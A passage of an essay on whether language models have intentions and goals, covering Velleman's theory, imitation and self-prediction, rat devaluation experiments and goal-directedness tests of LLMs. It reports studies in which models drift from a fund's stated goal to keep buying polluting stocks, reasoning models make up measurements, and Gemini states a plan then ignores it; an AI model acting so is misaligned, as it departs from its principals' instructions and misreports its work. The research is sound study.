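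The expectation must also cause the act it predicts. The sampling program guarantees this in a trivial sense, since it issues a command with a probability of 0.9 nine times in ten. But that program is outside the network, and if engineers used the same network only to score how natural a text sounds, the same prediction would not cause any act. The link can also run through the network's own processing, as when a model first writes "I'll hold the door for her". People who write this usually go on to do it, so having written the sentence makes the network more likely to produce the command to extend the arm.

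The wish is the hardest condition to meet. Training a base model in the detective's position gives it no opportunity to learn to bring about what it predicts, and its predictions come true much as the insomniac's does. Velleman later required less than a wish, allowing the aim of self-knowledge to belong to a mechanism below the level of the person. The sampling program might then supply that aim. But in 2004 Velleman withdrew this concession and held that the inclination to make sense of one's behaviour *is* the agent, functionally speaking. A program that draws random numbers has no such inclination. The network is a better candidate because it assigns higher probability to acts that fit the motives and circumstances described so far, although it will just as readily continue a story about someone whose conduct makes no sense.

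Finally, the expectation must represent itself as self-fulfilling. A base model that continues a weather report has no use for such a representation, but an assistant with access to a robot arm could use one, since what it reads next depends on what it outputs. Developers can also train models to predict their own behaviour, though *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that this training also changes the behaviour. An assistant's announced plan is therefore much closer to an intention in Velleman's sense than a base model's next word is, but it remains doubtful that even the assistant has the wish.

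Bratman raised a problem for the definition that is more serious for language models. If people tend to do whatever they expect to do, believing that they are about to trip over a step should make them want to trip, but people mostly try not to. If a pure predictor's input includes the remark that the robot always lowers its arm too early, however, the predictor will tend to lower the arm too early, because that is what normally follows such a remark.

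### Evidence and reasons

Velleman's theory also has to explain how people know what they will do. A passenger who has just decided to hold the door doesn't think back over past lift rides to find out whether they will. The philosopher Paul Grice objected that if deciding meant believing something without prior evidence, it would be "licensed wishful thinking". Grice thought that people infer what they will do from what they intend and what they are able to do, so the intention can't itself be the belief that they will do it.

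Velleman replies that forming the belief supplies the evidence. Once the passenger expects to hold the door, and knows that such expectations lead them to act, they have good grounds for the expectation. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, describes a consequence that Velleman calls epistemic freedom. The passenger could correctly predict "I'll hold the door" or "I'll let it close", because whichever they predicted would come true. Their prior evidence therefore doesn't commit them to either prediction.

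An agent still needs some basis for making one prediction rather than another. Holton describes one of the philosopher Rae Langton's worries about the theory, which involves a box containing a card that has whatever colour you believe it has. Any belief about the colour would be true, but it is hard to see how anyone could form one, since nothing favours red over blue. With the lift door, the needs of the person outside favour one prediction. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler make this kind of basis part of their definition of an intention, which is a belief that someone holds on the basis of practical reasoning. *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* is more ambitious and argues that practical reasoning itself reduces to a kind of reasoning about what is true.

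Davidson doubted that a person must believe he is doing something in order to do it intentionally. A man pressing hard on a stack of carbon paper may be making ten copies intentionally without knowing whether all ten are coming through. Defenders of the belief requirement answer that he intends only to try, or that he believes to some degree that he is making ten copies. The second answer suits language models, whose predictions are probabilities.

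Davidson thought the strongest argument against equating intention with belief was that reasons for intending to do something generally differ from reasons for believing that one will do it. The two are easy to confuse with language models, because the same sentence often serves as both. "Bob asked me to save the apple" is evidence that Alice will leave the apple, and it is also a reason for her to leave it. But for the person giving up smoking, ten failed attempts are strong evidence that they will smoke tonight and no reason to smoke. Similarly, a robot's log of leaving the last ten people outside is no reason to leave the eleventh. A model that does so just because of the log is treating its own action as something to predict.

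*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that Google's Gemma 2 models favoured actions that appeared frequently in their record. In a test where a model had to find the best of several options by trying them, the 27-billion-parameter version wrote a correct rationale 87% of the time. In 58% of those cases, however, it took the best-looking option it had already tried instead of the one the correct method selected. Reinforcement learning on the smaller models' own reasoning reduced their preference for frequent actions but did not remove it. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages may be out of date, but the result shows that a model can state a good reason for one action and then take another.

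### The case for self-prediction

Some AI researchers accept that language models only predict, but argue that prediction is enough for a kind of agency. When a model can run commands or talk to people, its outputs help cause what it reads next, so to predict its inputs well, it must predict itself. Knowing what users expect of it also helps, because their expectations affect what they write. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a mathematical framework for agents that predict both their perceptions and their own actions, and that treat themselves as part of the world they are uncertain about.

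On this approach, an action is roughly a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. "I extend my arm" fits this definition, but "the sun will rise" doesn't, because believing it has no effect on the sunrise. "The person gets in" also fits, so the definition has to exclude beliefs that come true only through another action, in this case extending the arm. A goal is then a result the predictor expects that depends on one of its actions.

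This is close to Velleman's theory without the wish, and it has the same trouble with "I'm going to trip". It also has trouble with ambitious goals, since an athlete can train for an Olympic medal while thinking they are unlikely to win one. Defenders can answer that the athlete has a persistent bias towards believing they will win, strong enough that their other expectations, such as those about diet and exercise, adjust to it. But a bias that steers behaviour towards a result looks a lot like a desire.

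A self-predictor must also know which facts its acts can change. Training on other people's behaviour doesn't teach this, and can teach the opposite.

### The prize and the frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. Demonstrators know where the prize is and always open that box. An imitator learns from recordings that show which box they opened and what they found, but not what they knew.

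When the imitator plays, it doesn't know where the prize is. It opens each box with probability 1/2, as the demonstrators did. Suppose it picks box 1. Let θ be the box with the prize and *a* the box it picks. If it treats its pick as an observation, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

so it is certain of finding the prize. It would be equally certain if it had picked box 2, and half the time it would be wrong.

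This inference is valid for a demonstrator's pick, because the position of the prize caused the pick. The imitator's pick came from a random draw. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat it as an intervention, written do(a = 1), which means setting a variable from outside and cutting its link with its usual causes. The pick then carries no information about θ, and

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

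The imitator can still learn from the effects of its act, such as what it finds when it opens the box, but not from the fact that it acted.

Calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what. If a host waited for the player's pick and then put the prize in that box, picking box 1 would make it certain that the prize was there, and the intervention would also give a probability of 1. The pick would then resemble an intention in Velleman's theory, where an intention brings about what it predicts. The imitator wrongly expects its pick to determine where the prize is even when someone has already hidden it.

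Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator picks the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an imitator that doesn't know which machine is best tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its estimated probability that machine 3 is best changes as follows.

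| | Own pick treated as evidence | Own pick treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before picking | 20% | 20% |
| After picking machine 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After winning nothing | 33% | 8% |

If the imitator treats its pick as evidence, it becomes more confident in the machine that has just failed to pay. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty picks for each method. When the imitator treated its picks as evidence, it played mostly a wrong machine in two of the three runs. Treating them as interventions led to the best machine in all three.

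For a language model, the hidden variable is what the writers of its training text knew or meant. Someone who writes "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" has usually seen the menu. If a model produces this sentence as a guess and then reads it back as ordinary text, the guess looks like good evidence that cheeseburgers are on the menu. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it twice. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also discusses the common complaint that such models don't understand the effects of their actions, and attributes it to this confusion between observing and intervening.

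The fault resembles that of the car that braked because its brake light was on. Shao treats both as confounding, in which a common cause makes two things occur together, but notes that research on the brake-light problem generally assumes that the input includes the relevant cause. The recordings of the prize game omit it.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy also resembles DAgger, in which an expert labels situations that the imitator has reached. In their remedy, the imitator picks first, an expert who can see the hidden fact then shows what they would have done, and training makes that choice more probable. DAgger was meant for imitators that copy imperfectly, but the false inference in the prize game affects even an imitator that predicts the demonstrators perfectly. Recordings alone generally can't provide this correction, because they contain only the acts of people who knew the hidden fact.

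### Why a larger model makes the same mistake

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that a larger model trained on more of the same data would not avoid the problem. In every recording of the prize game, the opened box contains the prize. The better a network predicts these recordings, the closer to 1 it puts the probability that an opened box contains the prize. That estimate is correct for the demonstrators' choices but too high when the network chooses the box itself. Likewise, a network that copies a stock trader without seeing the trader's private information will buy or sell at random and expect a profit either way.

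Scale could help indirectly, because a larger model might work out the hidden fact from details in its input. Its own act would then add no false evidence about that fact. Ortega and colleagues agree that the problem becomes small when the input is informative enough. But if the input doesn't contain enough information to identify the fact, a larger model can't work it out either.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related fault, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. In a simple game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. A network learns from players who choose at random, and engineers then have it act as a *winning* player would. Of the random players, 1/8 win with three diamonds and 1/4 win after starting with a heart, so only a third of winners started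 with a diamond.

The network therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. Yet when it does, it always plays the other two diamonds, because no other continuation wins. It makes its first choice as if a less competent player were going to finish the game. Someone with a plan in Bratman's sense would count on carrying out the rest of it.

### Training on the model's own acts

Both faults shrink when a network trains on the results of its own play. In the prize game, an imitator that opens many boxes at random finds the prize in about half of them. After training on those records, it predicts a 1/2 chance of finding the prize.

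In the card game, suppose the engineers retrain the network on only the games it won. A third of its games start with a diamond, and it wins all of these. The other two thirds start with a heart, and it wins half of these. Half of the winning games therefore start with a diamond, and so do half of the retrained network's games. Further rounds raise the share to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that in games of limited length, repeating this step leads towards an optimal policy if the network initially gives every move some chance.

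Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated padlock with 15 two-way switches. Ten of the correct positions were the same in every game and five varied. A player flipped one switch per turn until the padlock opened. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so they never needed more than 15 flips. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the experts' games. They then let it play, labelled its failures as failures, and trained it on those games too.

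The measure of delusion compares the network's probability that the padlock is open with the true probability. A score of zero means the two are equal, and a network that was certain the padlock was open when the true probability was one in four would score about 1.386.

| Training | Delusion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' games | 1.3863 | 16.28% |
| Experts' games, then its own | 0.1773 | 17.05% |
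| Random games only | Not given | 0.05% |

Training the network on its own games removed most of its false confidence but hardly changed how often it succeeded. It had learned nearly all of its skill by copying. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, the network trained only by copying would flip each switch once and then predict with near certainty that the padlock was open, although it had tried only four of the eight combinations.

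Douglas and colleagues also trained a network on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and had it play as a winner would, against an opponent that moved at random. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of training on its own games and to 0.83 after a second. When moving second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all the games it retrained on. When the network moved first, their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theory implies coherence only in the long run, so this doesn't refute it, but the better scores don't prove that the network had become more coherent.

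These were small networks playing artificial games. But reinforcement learning on a language model's own outputs gives it the same kind of feedback, so assistants should be less prone to both faults than base models, at least on tasks like those they were trained on.

Later evidence suggests that such models do respond differently to their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, on its own replies to 20 prompts and on four other assistants' replies to the same prompts. The assistant version was more certain about the next token when reading its own replies than when reading the others', but the base version showed no such difference. All five assistants were most certain when reading their own text, so the effect isn't just due to Llama's replies being easy to predict.

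This suggests that assistants implicitly recognise their own writing, but the prize game requires the more specific ability to trust their own guesses less than information from a better-informed source. For example, a model should trust the name of a paper's author less if it guessed the name than if someone who had read the title page supplied it. Greater certainty about its own text doesn't show how well a model does this.

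### Is it deciding or only good inference?

A system can treat its act as its own doing without having decided on it. The retrained imitator in the prize game, for example, gets the right answer, 1/2, from ordinary statistics about its past games, but still picks at random. Ortega and colleagues compare interventions to a mechanism in the brain that sends the senses a copy of each command to the muscles, which helps the brain tell the body's own movements from outside events. This mechanism keeps track of movements already under way but doesn't choose them.

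An act is evidence about a hidden fact only if it depended on that fact, whoever performed it. If the imitator watched a stranger open box 1 at random, it should again give a probability of 1/2 to the prize being in that box. But a person whose hand goes straight to the right drawer may sensibly take their own movement as a sign that they remember where the keys are.

A person's own choice can also be good evidence about someone else's. If two identical robots meet at a narrow doorway and run the same program on the same inputs, each can infer from its own choice to wait that the other will wait too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that self-prediction makes new forms of cooperation possible between agents running similar algorithms. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* connects the freedom to predict one's own acts with the debate between evidential decision theory, which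 counts what an act indicates, and causal decision theory, which counts only what it causes. People on both sides of that debate make decisions. A gambler who becomes sure of winning as soon as they have picked their numbers also makes a decision, and still buys the ticket on purpose.

Treating acts as interventions matters more when a system compares its options by their results. Suppose the imitator hears a faint croak from box 2, which makes it 80% likely that the prize is in box 1. The demonstrators always found the prize, so a system that treats each possible pick as evidence of where the prize is predicts certain success with either box. It then has no reason to prefer box 1, and if it picks at random, it wins half the time. A system that treats the picks as interventions predicts an 80% chance of success with box 1 and 20% with box 2, so it opens box 1 and wins 80% of the time.

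A pure copier that had learned from recordings with croaks would need neither forecast. It would open box 1 in 80% of such games, as the demonstrators did, and win 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). It would beat the system with the faulty forecasts without considering what either pick would lead to.

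## Tests of whether behaviour is aimed at its result

Someone who holds a lift door to let another person in will normally stop once it no longer matters whether that person gets in, but someone who does it purely out of routine may carry on. Since the 1980s, psychologists have used this difference to test whether an animal's behaviour is aimed at its result, and AI researchers have started adapting their methods to language models.

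### The lever and the spoiled food

In the standard experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then gives the rat pellets on their own, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After the rat has come to dislike the pellets, it gets access to the lever again. If it pressed the lever to get food it wanted, it should now press less. If the lever just triggers pressing, the rat's new dislike of the pellets should make no difference.

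The lever delivers no pellets in the final test. Otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing produces food it now dislikes, and it might press less for that reason alone. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days, so these rats fall ill without learning to dislike the pellets.

*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment of this kind by the psychologist Adams, in which animals with little practice beyond learning the task pressed less once the food was spoiled. Bouton (2021), drawing on work by Adams, Anthony Dickinson and others, reports in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that after longer training, rats often keep pressing for pellets they would refuse to eat. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed, because it depends on its expected result and how much that result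 is now worth. They call the second a habit, which a cue triggers regardless of what its result is now worth.

Whether a behaviour becomes a habit depends on how it is rewarded as well as how much it is practised. About 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when the lever works throughout a long session. When Bouton's laboratory rewarded pressing only during a 30-second tone, rats still pressed less for spoiled food after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. Only about half the tones in that experiment brought a pellet, and when every tone brought one, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suspects that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. Unexpected rewards or new surroundings can also make a habit goal-directed again, so the test shows only what controls the behaviour at the time.

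A rat might also press less after its food is spoiled because it feels generally unwell. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a design by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that deals with this by letting the rat press a lever for pellets or pull a chain for sugar solution. Before the test, the rat eats its fill of one of the two. A general loss of appetite would reduce both actions, but a goal-directed rat mainly reduces the one that brings the food it has just eaten.

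In another experiment from the same research, the rats still value the food, but it starts to arrive whether or not they press. They then press less, which suggests they had learned that pressing *produced* the food.

### From pressing to believing and wanting

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defended an argument they had first published in 1990. They hold that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action comes from a rational combination of a belief about its result and a desire for that result. Suppose a rat presses a lever to get food. Giving it food whether or not it presses should change its belief about what pressing does, and spoiling the food should change its desire for it. The rat passes if its pressing changes rationally in each case.

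This is close to Davidson's account of acting for a reason, but Heyes and Dickinson turned it into a test that an animal can fail. They wanted such a test because explanations by belief and desire are hard to rule out. People are tempted to say, for example, that a sunflower wants the sun, and nothing the sunflower does will prove them wrong.

A pigeon's pecking can fail such a test. A small light has always come before food, so the pigeon pecks at the light. The experimenter then withholds the food whenever the pigeon pecks. After many trials without food, the light no longer signals food and the pigeon stops pecking. Food then follows the light again, so the pigeon resumes pecking and loses the food. One bird went through this full cycle twice in 40 trials.

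The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that an animal in this position might still believe that approaching brings food, since it sometimes still gets food. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this doesn't explain the cycle, in which the pigeon starts pecking again just after not pecking has brought it food. An animal that wanted food and learned from the evidence would do the opposite.

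An animal can also fail the test for reasons other than habit. Dickinson and Dawson studied hungry rats that had learned to press for sugar solution. When the rats became thirsty instead, they changed their pressing only if they had already consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A rat without that experience may not know how much the solution is worth to a thirsty rat. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats ignored the food's loss of value after two or eight training sessions, took it into account after sixteen, and ignored it again after thirty-one. So failing the test early in training doesn't show that practice has turned an action into a habit.

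Passing is better evidence than failing, but what it shows depends on what counts as a belief. The rat has internal states that track what pressing the lever brings and how much it wants the food, and its behaviour depends on both. That meets most of List's definition of an intentional agent. Someone who thinks beliefs require language or consciousness will want further evidence, which no lever experiment will provide.

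### Stored values and recalculated ones

Two mechanisms can make a rat press a lever for food, and they produce the same behaviour until the food loses its value. Suppose the rat values pellets at 10 and sugar solution at 3. Pressing the lever brings pellets, and pulling a chain brings sugar solution.

One system stores a single number for each action, built up from past rewards: 10 for the lever and 3 for the chain. Researchers call these numbers cached values. The other system separately stores what each action brings and how much each food is worth, and works out an action's value when it has to choose. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless without letting the rat near the lever.

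| | Value of lever | Value of chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either system, before | 10 | 3 | Lever |
| Cached values, after | 10 | 3 | Lever |
| Recalculated values, after | 0 | 3 | Chain |

The first system stores no link between the lever and pellets, so the news about pellets can't affect the lever's value. That value changes only when the system presses the lever again. If each unrewarded press halves the value, it falls from 10 to 5 and then to 2.5, which is below the chain's 3, so this system also switches after two presses. Experimenters need the control group because the lever delivers nothing during the test, so this system would switch just as quickly if nobody had spoiled the pellets.

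The lift robot trained by Q-learning stores its values in the first way. It ended up with a value of 9 for extending its arm and 1 for keeping it folded. Suppose its engineers now set the reward for getting people aboard to zero. A robot that recalculates from results will keep its arm folded and save power. The trained robot will go on extending its arm until enough unrewarded trips have lowered the value it stores for doing so. Butlin would still count the trained robot as an agent, but its arm movement is not aimed at the result in the psychologists' sense.

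It is less clear how to run this test on version B, the robot that learned from recordings. That robot never received a reward, so its engineers can't set one to zero. They would first need to find something in the network that represents how much it matters whether people get in, and there may be no such thing. The test is easier to run on a language model in one way, because anyone can tell the model that a result no longer matters.

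### If the result were secured anyway

Another method keeps the result as valuable as before but guarantees that it will happen whatever the system does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on this idea. Informally, an agent intends to cause a result by acting if some other act would have been just as good for the agent had that act also been guaranteed to cause the result. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

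In symbols, the agent follows a policy π and could have followed another policy π′. It intends the results Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would have been under π]

and no smaller set of results would satisfy this. U is how good things turn out for the agent by its own lights, and E is the average the agent expects. The condition about smaller sets keeps side effects out. Y can contain several results because people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, as when Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the results are fixed, so that lucky results the agent had no influence over don't count.

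Suppose version C, the robot that forecasts outcomes, gains 10 if a person is inside the lift and loses 1 if it moves its arm. It gets 10 − 1 = 9 if it extends its arm and 0 if it doesn't. If the person were certain to get in anyway, keeping the arm folded would be worth 10, which is at least 9, so version C intends the person to get in. The doors staying open also counts as intended, because it is the means to that end. Delaying someone on the sixth floor doesn't count, because if that delay were certain but the person with the boxes were still left outside, keeping the arm folded would be worth 0, which is less than 9. This definition therefore matches Anscombe's view of known side effects, not the Stanford Encyclopedia's.

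Engineers can run the same test in practice by propping the doors open with a crate, so that the doors stay open without the arm. Version A still extends its arm, so it didn't intend to keep the doors open. Engineers would have to run the test on version B to see what it does.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition for such cases, which doesn't require knowing what the system wants. If a result is guaranteed whatever the system does, and the system then changes its behaviour, it counts as having intended that result. They prove that the two versions agree if the system would choose the best policy under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

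Few real systems meet that condition, and without it the behavioural version attributes intentions readily. A simple thermostat leaves the heating off when the sun has already warmed the room, so by this standard it intends the room to be warm. Version A would pass the crate test as soon as an engineer added an exception for crates. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition can apply to a very broad range of systems, and say it fits better the more a system resembles a rational agent.

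The definition doesn't solve two earlier problems. It treats the act as chosen, so it can't explain why the climber who loosened his grip out of nerves did not let go on purpose. It also concerns the intention *with which* someone acts, which Ward and colleagues explicitly distinguish from intentional action. Someone can doodle on purpose without aiming at any further result. So a system that doesn't meet the definition might still be acting intentionally under a more modest description, such as moving its arm.

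Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the trained system ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin directly in front of the system didn't change its behaviour, so it had not been running to get the coin. A system trained with coins in many places did change course to collect them. Both systems had seemed to be after the coin when it was in its usual place.

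The researchers also tried the method on GPT-4. A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user said "banana", but not when the user said "apple".

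A third test shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. A better explanation is that naming the explosive made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. The test secures a result for a language model by adding words to the prompt, and those words can change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the result.

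### Language models at work

A system can also fall short because it isn't capable enough, however much it aims at the result. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing how well a model does with how well it could do if it used all its abilities:

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

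In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could measure a block as often as it liked, with an error of about 10% each time. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring skill would let it average 17 cm but it averages 16 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

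The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. All eight measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when the whole task was to estimate a block's height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks. The researchers also tried reasoning models but found them hard to evaluate because these models often made up the measurements.

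These scores measure effort, but a person who makes little effort, measuring each block once and hoping for the best, is still building a tower on purpose. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained the models to finish quickly or keep answers short, and a model pursuing those aims as well would get a lower score for the task it was given.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran a test closer to the rat experiment. Their models managed a simulated investment fund whose stated goal was to minimise carbon emissions. They instructed each model to pursue profit first as a means to that goal, then return to cutting emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. After that, more profit had no use, much like the pellets after the injection. They tested whether the model would then stop buying profitable, polluting stocks and sell the ones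 it had.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku all drifted further from the stated goal after longer periods of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a misaligned purchase in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, and at worst was slow to sell. The models were generally worse at selling old stocks than at avoiding new ones.

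To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with an equally long stretch of one repeated token. In most cases, drift fell a lot, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then restored the users' messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. The more random strings there were, the more the models failed to do their job afterwards, as if they were continuing a pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made some misaligned purchases for the first time when it had to continue from GPT-4o mini's record. Many of the differences and correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence for pattern-matching only suggestive.

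If that explanation is right, the drift resembles a habit, because the record of the model's earlier actions acts as a cue that keeps the behaviour going after its purpose has gone. But a rat's habit lasts from one day to the next, whereas this one depends on the text the model is reading and would disappear in a new conversation. These models date from 2024, so their failures show what to look for but are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

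### Looking inside

Copying others and aiming at a result often lead to the same behaviour, so some researchers also examine a model's internals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through small mazes drawn in text. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless.

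The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few mistakes in these mazes, but 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned from its training text that keys go with progress in games. Removing the door is a good test because the key matters only as a means of opening it. The model usually treated the key that way, but sometimes it behaved like version A with the crate.

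The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct a map of the maze from the model's internal activity. The maps were rough, with about 75% of squares correct before the model reasoned about its move and 60% afterwards, but they usually placed the model and the goal near the right spot. The researchers could then compare each move with the reconstructed map as well as with the real maze. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. This makes the model look more goal-directed than its score suggests, because many of its wrong moves were sensible for the maze it seemed to represent.

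Some of that agreement must be luck, because in an open maze two of the four possible moves usually lead closer to any given square. And the fact that a map can be read from the model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it. The model's moves changed only when the researchers altered the activity in every layer at once. So there is only weak evidence that the map causes the moves, which Davidson's account requires.

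Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tested the link to action by changing only the fact in the prompt that should decide the action. The model had to pick one of six actions, such as choosing option A, vetoing or waiting. In one test, Qwen2.5-32B picked the right action 99.8% of the time when the decisive fact was present and 3.7% of the time when it was missing. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-Max scored 100% when they saw only the decisive fact, and about 3% when they saw only the surrounding details. A score based on this method also helped predict which models would identify the right file to edit when given reports of real software bugs.

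These results rule out that the models picked actions by how common they are. But version A would do very well on such a test, because its rule is triggered by someone with boxes and not by someone in a red coat. In the test that gave the models only the decisive fact, that fact even contained the code for the action. When Jia swapped in a decisive fact from a different case, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 96% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53%. Jia doesn't claim that the models are agents.

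Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose running the rat experiment on an AI agent. Two identical copies of the agent would learn which response to each cue earns which reward, one with brief training and the other with long training. The experimenters would then make one reward worthless, either by setting it to zero in a separate phase or by telling the copies it no longer has value, and test both copies without feedback.

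Schulz and Scheuber want to compare two theories of compulsive behaviour. They are interested in agents that keep responding for a worthless reward because the theories predict different things about such agents.

| | Weak control by goals | Habits that are too strong |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent keeps responding | After brief or long training | Only after long training |
| Whether it knows what each response earns | Poorly | Well |
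| After experimenters silence the link from cue to response | It keeps responding | It stops |

The last row would also be the most informative about intention. If an agent stops pursuing a worthless reward once its habit is switched off, it must have had a second way of choosing that took the reward's value into account. But experimenters can run this test only on an agent whose habitual and goal-directed parts they can tell apart, which may not be possible in a large language model.

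### Whose frame?

Some researchers doubt that any such test can settle whether a system has a goal. Abel and colleagues argue that anything with outputs can be described as having one. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, an observer needs a principle for deciding which goals count, and can't get it from the behaviour. The same problem arises in deciding where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

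Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They focus on definitions that count a system as goal-directed if assuming that it pursues some goal predicts its behaviour well. Under such a definition, a mouse wandering at random through a maze where every path ends in a black hole could count as pursuing the black hole, because its wandering is a perfect way of getting there. They also point out that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a researcher has to choose which of these to test. Probes have the same problem, because researchers must first decide which examples of having a goal to train them on.

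The experiments answer part of this. If something else sets the room to 20 degrees, the broken thermostat's output doesn't change, so it fails the test that Ward and colleagues propose. The black hole fails too, since their definition excludes results that would come about whatever the agent did. As for the level of detail, experimenters have for decades separated wanting food in general from wanting a particular food by feeding a rat one food until it is full and then offering it a choice. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a recent version in which the foods differ only in flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less for one flavour of a liquid food after filling up on that flavour than after filling up on another.

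Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but this is equally true of people. A passenger holding a lift door may want to help a colleague, to be seen helping one, or both, and may not know which. It doesn't follow that the passenger isn't trying to keep the door open.

The point about boundaries is stronger. If crates keep causing trouble, the engineer who maintains version A will rewrite its rule, so the engineer and robot together will adapt. Getting people aboard is therefore a goal of the two together, though not of the robot alone. But this answers a question about a different system. Once someone has specified which system they mean, which result, and what would count as a change in behaviour, they can't decide what happens when the crate goes in, and the robot may still fail.

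That reply works well for simple behaviour, such as an arm that either comes out or doesn't, because it leaves little to the observer's judgement. It works less well for language models, whose answers vary with almost any change in the wording of the prompt. Ward and colleagues had to judge whether two answers differed in meaning, and another observer could have judged differently.

### A good enough copy

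The more serious worry is that a system that copies goal-directed people could pass every one of these tests. People don't hold out an arm when a crate is already propping the doors open. If the recordings include enough crates, version B won't either, and nobody will be able to tell from its behaviour that it doesn't have the goal of letting people in. The problem is worse for language models, because their training data also includes descriptions of the tests and of how people and rats respond to them.

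Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that either described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. None of those on models trained on text had tested whether the model was just extrapolating from that text. Schulz and Scheuber want every such study to rule this out, and they suggest first asking language models from other developers to predict the result. They tried this on a study in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers after reading about traumatic events, and three other models correctly predicted the rise from the written materials. The original result therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious state or just continuing the story plausibly.

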